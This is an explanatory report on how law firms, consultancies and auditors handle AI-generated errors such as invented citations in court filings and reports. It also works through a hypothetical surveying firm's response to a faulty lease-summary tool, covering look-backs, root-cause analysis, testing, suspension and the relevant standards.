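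The Pinsent Masons case began with a routine application to transfer one insolvency practitioner's cases to another. The judge (Mullen, 2026, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*) had asked the firm what power he had to release a departing liquidator from liability. On 30 March the firm replied that rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules gave him express power, and set out the wording in italics. The judge looked up the rule and found nothing of the sort in it, then searched the rules for phrases from the supposed quotation and could not find them anywhere.

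When the court asked for an explanation, the firm wrote that it had intended the passage as a "summary conclusion" drawn from several parts of the rule, not as a direct quotation. The judge could not accept this, because the first letter had introduced the words with "provides as follows". The Law Gazette reports that the firm had also used AI to write the second letter.

The two letters made the judge doubt everything else the firm had filed. Judges nearly always decide this type of application on paper, but he directed the client, whom he considered blameless, to come to court and confirm his own witness statement. He also ordered the lawyers responsible to give written evidence and attend. The client changed solicitors, and the new firm obtained the transfer by consent on 8 May. The judge said his ruling of 22 May should serve as a public admonishment of Pinsent Masons and two of its lawyers.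 The firm apologised and referred itself to the SRA.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which also represents foreign authorities in extradition cases, cited two non-existent cases in the High Court while opposing appeals against extradition to Romania. According to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026), the fake cases first appeared in the CPS's grounds of opposition, and junior counsel then repeated them in another document. Nobody noticed them when the court decided whether to allow the appeals to proceed. By February the CPS had stopped relying on them, but its main written argument did not explain why.

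Rowe reports in *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* that the CPS was told about the false cases before the hearing. The CPS apologised, and in a letter of 3 March it accepted that the citations had probably come from AI. It said the real failing was human, because the reviewing lawyer had not properly checked the document. Sweeting (2026) accepted the apology in his judgment of 8 July in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*. The false cases had not affected the result, but he described the episode publicly because such an error could have had serious consequences in another case.

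### False references in consultants' reports

A consultant's report may have no opponent or judge to check it. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report it had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to write. The report examined a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the works it cited did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte issued a revised version in October, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee.

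The next month, a local news outlet found references to non-existent papers in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador at a cost of nearly C$1.6 million. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of research citations, but not to write the plan. It stood by its recommendations and said it would correct the citations.

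| Case | Who found the error | Response | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia, October 2025 | An academic reader | Revised the report and disclosed the use of AI | Repaid the last instalment of the fee |
| Deloitte Canada, November 2025 | A local news outlet | Said it would correct the citations | Recommendations unchanged |
| Sullivan & Cromwell, April 2026 | Opposing lawyers | Told the judge within days, listed the corrections and rechecked every filing in the matter | Corrected motion and public apology |
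| Pinsent Masons, May 2026 | The judge | Sent a second misleading letter, then apologised and referred itself to the SRA | Public admonishment of the firm and two lawyers |
| CPS, July 2026 | Someone who raised it before the hearing | Apologised and checked the same lawyer's other cases | Apology accepted, but the judge described the error in his ruling |

In the four cases where the finder is known, someone outside the organisation found the error. A firm that corrects an error before anyone else notices is less likely to make the news, so these cases do not show that firms seldom find their own mistakes.

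Firms also publish research to attract business, and if it contains errors, there is no single client to notify. EY Canada, for example, recalled its report on loyalty points in May 2026. Recalling a public report removes the firm's own copy, but not the figures others have already quoted. The firm should leave a notice at the original web address that says what was wrong, and write to anyone it knows has cited the report. If it also used the research in client advice, it should check that advice separately.

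### Whether a new reference repairs the claim

Rudge also told the Guardian that in some places Deloitte's revised report had replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones. To him, this suggested that the original claim had not been based on any particular source. Deloitte said in the revised report that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department agreed that the recommendations had not changed.

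A report can contain invented references and still reach sound findings. A report on a computer system, for example, may draw most of its findings from the system itself, its documents and interviews with staff. If a consultant has compared the system's rules with the legislation and found a mismatch, an invented article in the footnote does not invalidate that finding, because the comparison did not depend on the article.

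Other claims depend entirely on their sources. If the only support for a statement about the law is an invented quotation from a judge, the statement has no support until somebody researches the point again. That research has to allow for the possibility that the claim is wrong. If 20 of 100 studies support a claim and 80 contradict it, a consultant who searches only for support can find five real, respectable references and still issue a corrected report that misleads.

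An American court has taken a similar view of legal filings. Vaquill AI reports that in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025), lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up rather than a correction. A legal argument relies more on its authorities than a consultant's report does on its footnotes, so the comparison is closest where the report describes the law.

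A firm that wants to show that its findings survived would need to go through the false references one by one:

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Do notes from the time show what the claim was based on? | Treat the claim as unsupported |
| Does a fresh search, including for contrary evidence, support it? | Change or remove the claim |
| Do the conclusions still follow without any claim that was changed or removed? | Change the conclusions and tell the client |

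Rudge's objection shows that corrected references and Deloitte's assurance are weak evidence that the firm's recommendations were right, though it does not establish that any were wrong. A client in the department's position could reasonably have asked for the completed table.

### How courts treat admissions and supervisors

Courts often punish the response to a false citation more severely than the original mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case, two New York lawyers stood by invented cases when challenged and submitted judgments that ChatGPT had also made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge fined them and their firm US$5,000, partly because they had "doubled down" instead of promptly correcting the record.

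Later courts have said that lawyers might have received lighter sanctions if they had been candid about their errors. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), as quoted by Vaquill AI, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer US$2,500 and said that it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the lawyers filed a motion to correct their errors but did not disclose in it that they had used AI. The Ninth Circuit fined them US$2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said that disclosure and an apology in that motion might have led to lesser sanctions, and that a lawyer who learns of an error must immediately tell both the court and the other side where it came from. A Colorado lawyer who discovered false citations before a hearing, kept quiet and then falsely blamed an intern was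 suspended for a year and a day, though he had to serve only 90 days.

Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, found the same pattern in a review of 100 recent cases. The seriousness of the error set a baseline, and candour, delay, concealment and attempts to blame others often affected how severe the consequences became. Lawyers who conceal errors may also have made worse ones, so the effect of candour alone is hard to isolate. But the judges in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* cited candour as a reason for their decisions, and because of Pinsent Masons' second letter, a question about one rule became a hearing about the firm's honesty.

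Supervisors are still accountable when a junior used the AI tool. The Law Gazette reports that the judge in the Pinsent Masons case thought the junior lawyer had "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process" to an AI program. He nevertheless directed his admonishment at the firm, the solicitor and the partner, who had failed to supervise. Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence* adds that the firm was trialling the tool, which might have been a reason to check its work more closely.

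The same reasoning applies when the false material comes from outside the firm. According to Wilbur, Alberta's Court of Appeal held in 2025 that a lawyer was ultimately responsible for invented cases in a document that a contractor had drafted. The Independent's *UK judge warns of risk to justice* describes a £90 million English lawsuit in which a solicitor relied on legal research his client had done with AI. Eighteen cases cited in the lawsuit did not exist. The High Court called it extraordinary that a lawyer should rely on a client for legal research, and referred the solicitor to his regulator. It also warned that presenting false material as genuine could be contempt of court or, in the worst cases, the crime of perverting the course of justice.

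Most penalties are much smaller than the publicity suggests. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that about 19% of recorded incidents led to a fine and that most of the 51 American fines were below US$5,000. In October 2026, Vaquill AI counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 of which recorded a professional sanction. Where there was a dollar figure, the median was US$3,000 and the largest was US$110,204, in *Couvrette*. These figures mix fines with orders to pay the other side's costs, and leave out what a firm loses when clients leave.

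### What the Charlotin database counts

Many of these figures come from one public database, which Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025 to find out how common hallucinations in court were. It listed 2,334 cases in late November 2026, up from 1,455 in mid-May (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin normally adds an entry only when a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material an AI system had made up. A few entries cover decisions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The total is therefore not a count of sanctions or of lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries in October, Vaquill AI counted 885 that involved people representing themselves.

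The database omits false citations that no judge notices and errors that lawyers correct without a court mentioning them. Coverage is strongest in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited non-existent precedent in High Court* reports that the lawyer Matthew Lee keeps a separate British register, which had 101 entries in November, and that he warns that many lower courts do not publish their decisions. No one knows how many AI-assisted documents lawyers filed in total, so the database cannot give an error rate.

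Robert reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and does not think hallucinations are a major problem overall. He sells a citation-checking tool, so he would have a commercial interest in saying the opposite.

The counts for the latest quarters are likely to rise, however, because Charlotin keeps adding older decisions. The quarterly figures imply that the database now contains about 1,400 decisions from before April. In mid-May, seven weeks into the second quarter, it listed only 1,455 in total. The courts are unlikely to have issued so few decisions in those seven weeks, since the count for the whole quarter later reached 435, so Charlotin probably added many of them afterwards. Some of the recent decline may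 disappear as more decisions are added.

A separate Canadian count shows no decline. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 104 decisions involving case law invented by AI in 2025 and 146 in less than nine months of 2026. About 83% concerned people representing themselves, so the figures are weak evidence of how well law firms check their work. Only 23% of the decisions led to severe sanctions, while 42% led to a warning and the rest to no recorded sanction.

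### How far to look back

A firm that finds an error in released work has to decide which other work to recheck. Sullivan & Cromwell rechecked the filings in one matter, which would miss any mistakes the same lawyers made for other clients. The CPS rechecked 78 other cases linked to the lawyer in question and found nothing of concern, but that search would miss any errors by colleagues who used AI in the same way.

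If the 78 cases had been a random sample from a larger caseload, finding no errors would have ruled out only an error rate above about 3.8%. If they were the lawyer's entire caseload, there is no sampling error, but the result still covers only one person. In November 2026 it emerged that a different CPS lawyer had cited a non-existent case in the High Court. She said she had meant a real case from 15 years earlier, but two judges called this explanation unsatisfactory. UA.News reports that the reference probably came from an AI summary in an internet search. The CPS then reminded staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources.

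The surveying firm knows more about its error, so it can search for other summaries that the same cause could have affected. Suppose it has used the same version of the tool for six months and summarised 60 leases a month on the landlord's form. It then has 300 released summaries from the five earlier months to check. A surveyor can compare their break dates with the leases in 15 hours, at three minutes each. If the tool and the reviewers performed as they did this month, about 19 of the 300 are wrong.

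A random dip sample would be a poor substitute, because a look-back has to find every client affected. About 20 of the 24,000 summaries the firm released in those six months would have this error, and a sample of 300 would have more than three chances in four of including none of them.

The surveyor should begin the search with the leases whose notice deadlines come soonest, working out the dates from the leases themselves. The error makes deadlines in the summaries later than they should be, so sorting by those dates would put the affected leases too far down the list. The firm should warn each affected client as soon as it finds the error in that client's summary, instead of waiting to send all the letters together.

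The firm should stop the look-back only when it can explain why the error could not have occurred in the work it did not check. If it cannot identify a cause, it may have to check all work of comparable risk that the tool produced in the period, such as every summary with a break right.

### Refunds and compensation

If the café chain gives valid notice before the real deadline, it may have lost only some time. The firm could correct the summary free of charge and refund its fee. A refund is a natural remedy when the client paid for work that was not good enough, as in Deloitte's repayment to the Australian government.

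A refund helps much less when the client has already acted on the error. Suppose the look-back finds a bookshop that missed its deadline last month and now owes five more years' rent at £60,000 a year. The fee for the summary might have been £200, while the loss could reach £300,000, less whatever the bookshop recovers by subletting. The firm should tell the bookshop that the deadline in the summary was wrong, suggest that it take independent legal advice, and notify the insurer the same day. A solicitor can check whether the landlord would accept late notice or a payment to end the lease early. The bookshop should not have to negotiate alone, because a quick agreement would also reduce what the firm or its insurer may have to pay.

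## Finding the cause and changing the process

The surveying firm has corrected the café chain's break date and finished its look-back, but the tool still counts break dates from the day the parties signed. The firm summarises about 60 leases a month on that landlord's form. If the parties signed late in about a quarter of them, as they did in nine of the 35 the firm held back, the tool will get about 15 drafts wrong next month. Reviewers who catch three-quarters of those will miss about four. At that rate, the firm would mislead more than 40 clients a year, even if it later corrected every error.

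To stop an error from recurring, the firm has to find its cause and then take corrective action, which means changing the tool, the workflow or the training to remove that cause. In a 2024 review of large audit firms, the FRC defined a root cause as the core factor that sets off the chain of events leading to an outcome, good or bad. Root-cause analysis is the search for that factor.

### Four explanations for one wrong date

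The tool gave the café chain a break date that was about three months too late, and a reviewer approved it. Three explanations concern how the wrong date got into the draft, and a fourth concerns why the reviewer missed it.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Corrective action | Test that the action worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source scan lacked a page | The saved text has no definitions page, so the model never had the start date of the term | Software checks page and clause numbers for gaps and stops the lease | Staff upload leases with one page removed. The software should stop every one. |
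| The prompt omitted a condition | The text is complete, but nothing in the prompt tells the model to count from the start of the term | Add the condition to the prompt | The new prompt gives the right date on late-signed leases and breaks nothing else in the test set |
| The model misread the clause | The text is complete and the prompt is clear, but the date is still wrong | The model extracts the start date, and ordinary code adds the five years | The extracted start dates match the leases, including leases the developers have not seen |
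| The reviewer had too little time | Reviews that week averaged seven minutes instead of 14 | Limit the number of summaries each surveyor reviews in a day | Reviews take longer, and surveyors catch more planted errors |

The firm can't rule out a missing page just because every wrong date was in a lease signed after the term began. If the landlord's scans all lacked the definitions page, the mistake would still show only in those leases, because counting from the date of signature gives the right date in the others. The firm has to open the saved text to check whether the page is there.

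If the text is complete, the firm can add the condition to the prompt and rerun the affected leases. It should run them several times, because the answers can vary. If the dates are right every time, changing the prompt is enough, even if a better model would not have needed the instruction. If some are still wrong, the firm should stop using the model for the calculation. It could also retrain the model on leases (fine-tuning), but the FRC warns that this can worsen performance on other tasks and undermine reliance on the supplier's tests.

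None of these repairs would help a hurried reviewer. The firm should ask the surveyor what happened and compare the answer with the records. Audit firms in the FRC's review checked timesheets when staff blamed a high workload. The firm should also ask why time was short. If a manager had promised the landlord's tenants next-day delivery, an email telling surveyors to take more care would not remove the cause.

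According to the PCAOB's *Spotlight* (2024) on root-cause analysis, several causes can combine to produce one problem, and there may be no single solution. The café chain received a wrong date because the tool made a mistake and a reviewer missed it, so the firm may need two corrective actions. Fixing only the tool would prevent this error, but hurried reviewers would still miss others. With more time, reviewers would catch more errors of every kind, but reviews would cost more each month and some wrong dates would still go out.

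### How much testing a repair needs

The amount of testing needed depends on how often the error used to occur. The old prompt got every late-signed lease wrong, so even ten right answers in a row would be strong evidence that the new prompt has changed something, but they would not show that the error is now rare. To rule out an error rate above 5% in late-signed leases, the firm needs to test 59 of them without a mistake.

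The look-back covered 300 older leases. About 77 of them were probably signed late, and surveyors have already worked out the right dates. The firm can give 18 of these to the developers and keep 59 for the final test, rather than spend four months collecting 59 new ones at 15 a month.

To judge a change in reviewing, the firm needs to compare results from before and after it. If surveyors caught 20 of 40 planted errors before the limit on daily reviews and 30 of 40 afterwards, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference. The firm should also check that reviews now take longer. If the detection rate rose but reviews still take seven minutes, something else caused the improvement, and it may not last.

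### The ISQM 1 cycle

Audit firms have to follow a formal version of this process, set out in International Standard on Quality Management 1 (ISQM 1), which has applied since 15 December 2022. ISQM 1 covers the whole system a firm uses to manage the quality of its audits, including any AI tools. The table applies the standard to the contract tool that skipped every contract longer than 100 pages.

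| Stage | What the audit firm does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Collects information suggesting that something in its system may not work | A review of a completed audit reveals a 140-page contract that the tool never scored |
| Deficiency | Decides whether the system really fails to keep a risk acceptably low | Nobody compares the number of contracts uploaded with the number scored, so this is a deficiency |
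| Severity and pervasiveness | Judges how serious the problem is and how far it extends | Fourteen audits used the tool, and six of them had long contracts |
| Root cause | Investigates why it happened | The software cut off long files, and the certification tests contained only short ones |
| Remedy | Designs and carries out a response to the root cause | Split long files, compare the two counts, and add long contracts to the tests |
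| Check of the remedy | Evaluates whether the response works, and tries again if it does not | The next six audits with long contracts have no unscored files |

The two middle stages overlap in practice. A firm needs to know the root cause to judge how far a problem extends, because a fault in the software could affect all 14 audits, while one auditor's choice of settings would affect only that auditor's work.

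ISQM 1 requires root-cause analysis only for deficiencies, and not every finding is a deficiency. For example, one contract might have gone unscored because its file was corrupted, and an auditor noticed and read it by hand. One firm in the FRC's review nevertheless analysed every finding about its quality system. A template from SAICA, the South African accountancy body, has columns for each remedy's deadline and the person responsible for it. Without these, a remedy can stay on a list indefinitely.

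The ICAEW describes the process as a continuous circle, in which a review of each remedy feeds into the next round of monitoring. If the counts still differ at the final check, that is a new finding, and the first analysis may have missed the cause.

The FRC found that practice varied widely among the six firms. All six analysed the causes of faults that outside inspectors found in individual audits, with deadlines ranging from three weeks to 60 days. They were less consistent about faults in the quality system, and one had not yet started analysing those. The FRC did not test the results of the analyses, so its review does not show how often the firms identified the right cause. Without an interim restriction, the lease tool would produce about 30 more wrong drafts in 60 days, so a deadline that long would not suit it.

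### ISO/IEC 42001 and QC 1000

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI systems in any kind of organisation. It defines a nonconformity as a failure to meet a requirement, whether that requirement comes from the standard itself or from the organisation's own rules. Releasing a lease summary without its review record could therefore be a nonconformity.

The organisation must first control and correct the nonconformity and deal with its consequences. It then reviews what happened, finds the causes, and looks for similar nonconformities that exist or could occur. It takes any action needed, checks whether it worked, and changes its management system if necessary. It must also keep records of the problem, the actions and the results.

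This sequence starts earlier than the one in ISQM 1 because the organisation must consider the causes of every nonconformity, without first deciding whether it amounts to a deficiency in the system. The response need only be proportionate to the effects, so a short note may be enough for a missing record. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but the certificate covers how the organisation manages AI and does not establish how many lease summaries are right.

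QC 1000, the PCAOB's standard for firms that audit companies listed in the US, takes effect on 15 December 2026, after the PCAOB postponed it by a year. The PCAOB's older quality standards apply until then. The PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments on 9 September 2026 that kept the new date, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved them on 2 November, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

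QC 1000 requires a firm to analyse the root cause of every deficiency in its quality system, in proportion to how serious and widespread the deficiency is. The firm may group similar deficiencies. It must then monitor whether its remedy works and keep acting until the deficiency is gone. Staff generally cannot monitor their own work, so the engineer who rewrote a prompt should not be the one to declare it fixed. Firms may also learn from successes. If one office caught all its wrong break dates, its review method might show what the other offices lack.

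The amendments narrowed one duty that matters for AI errors. The original text required a firm that found a deficiency in one audit to evaluate whether similar ones existed in others. The PCAOB explains that a firm now has to do this only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. A misfiled record of the tool's settings might not require a wider search. If the tool skipped contracts, the firm would still have to check other audits, because the auditor may lack evidence about revenue. The change reduces the work that small faults create, but a firm could miss a common cause if it treats each one as harmless.

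### Law, professional rules and voluntary standards

These documents differ in how far they bind a firm:

| Document | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Organisations that provide or use AI systems within its scope |
| QC 1000 | Audit standard with the force of US securities law, once it takes effect | Audit firms under the PCAOB's authority |
| ISQM (UK) 1 | Professional standard with legal backing | UK audit firms |
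| RICS standard on AI | Professional rule | RICS members and regulated firms |
| FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI | Guidance | Nobody, though it indicates what the regulator considers good practice |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Only organisations that adopt it or promise it in a contract |

Pullinger and Rowlands expect judges to take RICS standards into account, and RICS uses them in disciplinary cases. Their standard uses "must" for mandatory requirements and "should" for recommended practice, which a firm may replace with an equally good alternative. If the standard conflicts with legislation, the law prevails, and the firm must record the conflict and report it to RICS.

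The surveying firm does not have to follow ISQM 1 or QC 1000 because it does not audit accounts. It could still use the same cycle, which takes little work for a single tool.

### Restricting the tool while the cause remains

Finding and testing a repair takes time, and the firm has to decide what staff may do with the tool in the meantime. It could write a graduated response like this:

| Step | What changes | Possible trigger | Who may order it |
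|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Surveyors receive an example of the error and the clause to check | One major error whose cause could recur | Head of the lease team |
| Require full review | A second surveyor checks every affected summary against its lease | The same error appears again, or the monthly chart raises an alarm | Head of the lease team |
| Narrow the permitted use | Staff summarise one type of lease without the tool | Errors cluster in leases that staff can recognise before they upload them | Head of the lease team |
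| Suspend | The software blocks new summaries, and the firm holds unreleased ones | Released errors exceed the tolerance and nobody knows why, or reviewers cannot reliably catch them | Any surveyor until the end of the next working day, then the director responsible for professional risk |
| Restore | Use resumes in stages | The repair passes its tests, and so does the full test set | Only the director |

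The firm does not have to take the steps in order. Here it already knows of nine more wrong drafts on one landlord's form, so it should narrow the tool's use immediately. A warning alone would rely on the same reviewers who missed the café chain's error.

Suspending the whole tool could harm more clients than suspending it only for the landlord's leases. Suppose a surveyor needs two hours to write a summary by hand, and 2% of handwritten summaries contain a major error, as in the earlier comparison. Writing the landlord's 60 summaries by hand would take 120 hours a month and produce about one faulty summary instead of four. Writing all 4,000 by hand would take 8,000 hours and produce about 80 faulty summaries instead of 40. Rushed staff might make even more errors. Suspending the whole tool makes sense when the firm cannot tell which outputs are affected, or when the tool's errors have become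 more common or more harmful than those of the alternative.

The FRC lists conditions that may justify tighter limits on a tool, including narrow testing, performance that changes with small variations in the prompt, and deficiencies that review may not reliably identify. It also suggests building rules into the software for when to escalate a problem and how to fail safely. The surveying firm could have the software send a lease straight to a surveyor whenever the signature date differs from the start of the term. This would restrict the tool only where the known error can occur, so staff could keep using it for the landlord's other leases.

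### Who may stop and restart it

The RICS standard requires a firm's AI policy to set out the roles, responsibilities and liabilities of everyone involved in buying or using AI. It does not specify who may suspend a tool, so the policy is a natural place to name that person. The policy should also name a deputy, because an error may be discovered when the director is on holiday.

It should be easier to stop the tool than to restart it. If a surveyor suspends it by mistake, the firm loses a day or two of output, but if a manager with a backlog restarts it too soon, clients may receive wrong deadlines for months before another sample reveals the problem. A surveyor acting in good faith should therefore be able to stop the tool without first proving that it is faulty.

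Before restoring the tool, the firm can run it in parallel with manual work. The FRC describes a similar approach to new tools, where a few audit teams try the tool and often carry out the usual procedures in full as well. For two weeks, surveyors would write the landlord's summaries by hand while the tool also drafted them, and a colleague would compare the two versions. This can reveal problems that the 59 old leases cannot, such as a fault in how the software handles new uploads.

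The firm then has to update two records. The first is its register of AI systems. Pullinger and Rowlands require this register to list each system's purpose, date of first use and next review date. After a serious error, the firm should bring that review forward, perhaps to a month after the tool returns to use. The second is its risk register, which gives each risk a rating (such as red, amber or green), a plan for managing it and a statement of how much risk the firm will accept. The firm should change the rating for wrong outputs as soon as it finds the error, without waiting for the quarterly update.

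### What the supplier can provide

The cause may lie in software that the firm cannot inspect. Before buying an AI system, RICS firms must ask the supplier in writing about liability, the system's environmental impact, who took part in its development, whether it complies with data and confidentiality laws, what permissions the supplier has for personal data, and how accurate, relevant and diverse the training data are. If the supplier does not answer fully, the firm must identify the resulting risks and record them in its risk register.

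The answers would do little to explain a wrong break date. Training data are usually unavailable in any case, since the FRC notes that audit firms typically get their models from outside providers who may not share them. Nor does the RICS list require firms to ask about updates or about faults that other customers have reported. A firm that wants this information should negotiate for it in the contract:

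- notice before the supplier changes the model, the prompts or the software that reads documents
- the option to keep or return to an earlier version while the firm tests a new one
- prompt notice of serious faults, including faults that other customers have found
- records of which version produced each output, and help with root-cause analysis
- a reduction in fees while a fault in the product forces the firm to suspend it.

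A small firm may have to accept the standard terms of its lease software supplier, which may itself have little influence over the company that makes the underlying model. If the supplier cannot promise notice of changes, the firm has to run its own test set more often. QC 1000 similarly requires auditors to understand how a supplier develops and maintains a resource, and to supplement or adapt that resource where necessary.

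The firm should also report the fault to the supplier. Other customers may be sending out the same wrong dates, and the supplier can compare their cases. RICS firms must not upload confidential data to an AI system without the written consent of those affected, and the firm should be similarly careful about what it sends through a supplier's support channel. Sending an invented lease that reproduces the mistake is safer than sending the café chain's lease.

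### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on "deployers", organisations that use high-risk AI systems in their work. Most professional services work falls outside the high-risk category. For example, tools that summarise commercial leases or help a solicitor research a client's case are not high-risk. The category includes certain systems that courts, or arbitrators in a similar role, use to research and apply the law.

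Professional firms are more likely to be covered by the rules as employers or advisers. An accounting firm that uses AI to filter job applications or evaluate its staff is generally using a high-risk system, and so is a consultancy that uses AI to screen candidates for a client. Some systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are also high-risk. The Act can apply to a British firm if people in the EU use the system's output.

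A deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them.

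If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. A firm that found its recruitment tool was unlawfully rejecting older applicants would therefore have to do more than warn its staff. Deployers must also report serious incidents immediately. A consultancy that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, can take on the heavier duties of a provider.

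These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amending legislation has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for recruitment, credit and the other uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery. A professional firm will usually need to plan for December 2027.

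### Discipline and the reporting of errors

Once the firm knows that a surveyor passed a wrong break date, it must decide whether to discipline them. One argument for discipline is that the RICS standard requires a named surveyor to accept responsibility for an output, which means little if nothing happens to a surveyor who signs without looking. Discipline also makes reviewers bear some of the consequences of mistakes that would otherwise fall on the client. QC 1000 calls for firms to hold staff accountable for what they do and fail to do, and to give quality a critical part in pay decisions.

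The case against disciplining staff for errors is that the firm depends on them to report those errors. A surveyor who notices that last month's summary was wrong may be the only person who knows. If reporting it leads to a warning, the surveyor has a reason to keep quiet, and the firm loses the chance to find the 19 other clients whose summaries contain the same mistake.

Research in auditing supports this concern. In an experiment reported in *Error Management in Audit Firms* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2014), audit staff were more willing to report errors when the office treated mistakes as something to learn from than when it punished them. The staff responded to hypothetical situations, so the study measured what they said they would do.

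*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared drug errors in eight hospital nursing units. The better-led units had higher rates of detected errors. Edmondson attributed this to their nurses being more willing to discuss mistakes, rather than making more of them. Eight units is a small sample, but the result suggests that a firm that ranks its teams by the number of errors they report could mistake openness for poor performance.

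The largest change was in aviation. In 2001 Denmark introduced confidential reporting for air traffic controllers and protected those who reported from punishment. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the aviation safety group GAIN, puts the number of reports at 980 in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The increase cannot be credited to protection alone, because the same reform made reporting compulsory. The figures also do not measure whether flying became safer.

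None of these studies involved people reviewing AI outputs, but they agree that punishment discourages reporting. The FRC advises audit firms to hold root-cause interviews in an atmosphere where people can speak honestly, and warns that junior staff may not contradict senior colleagues in a group. A surveyor who thinks the partner's delivery promise caused the error should be able to say so in private.

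Punishing people for the number of errors they miss would also be unfair, because much of the variation is luck. Suppose 20 equally good surveyors each review eight faulty drafts a month and have a 75% chance of catching each one. Each would miss two a month on average. In a typical month, about two of the 20 would miss four or more, and another two would miss none.

A firm can hold people accountable without discouraging them from reporting errors if it disciplines them for their conduct rather than for the outcome. Ticking the review box without opening the lease, hiding a known error and using a suspended tool are choices that deserve consequences even if no client suffers. An honest miss that the surveyor reports promptly should lead to an analysis of the cause. QC 1000 similarly combines rules on accountability with a requirement that firms protect people who raise complaints from retaliation.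 The largest firms must also offer them a confidential and anonymous channel.

For cases in between, the psychologist James Reason popularised a substitution test, in which an investigator asks whether a similarly qualified person would probably have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. The surveying firm can run this test by planting the same wrong break date in drafts for ten other surveyors and giving them seven minutes each. If five miss it, disciplining the first surveyor would change very little, and the firm should look at the manager who set the pace.
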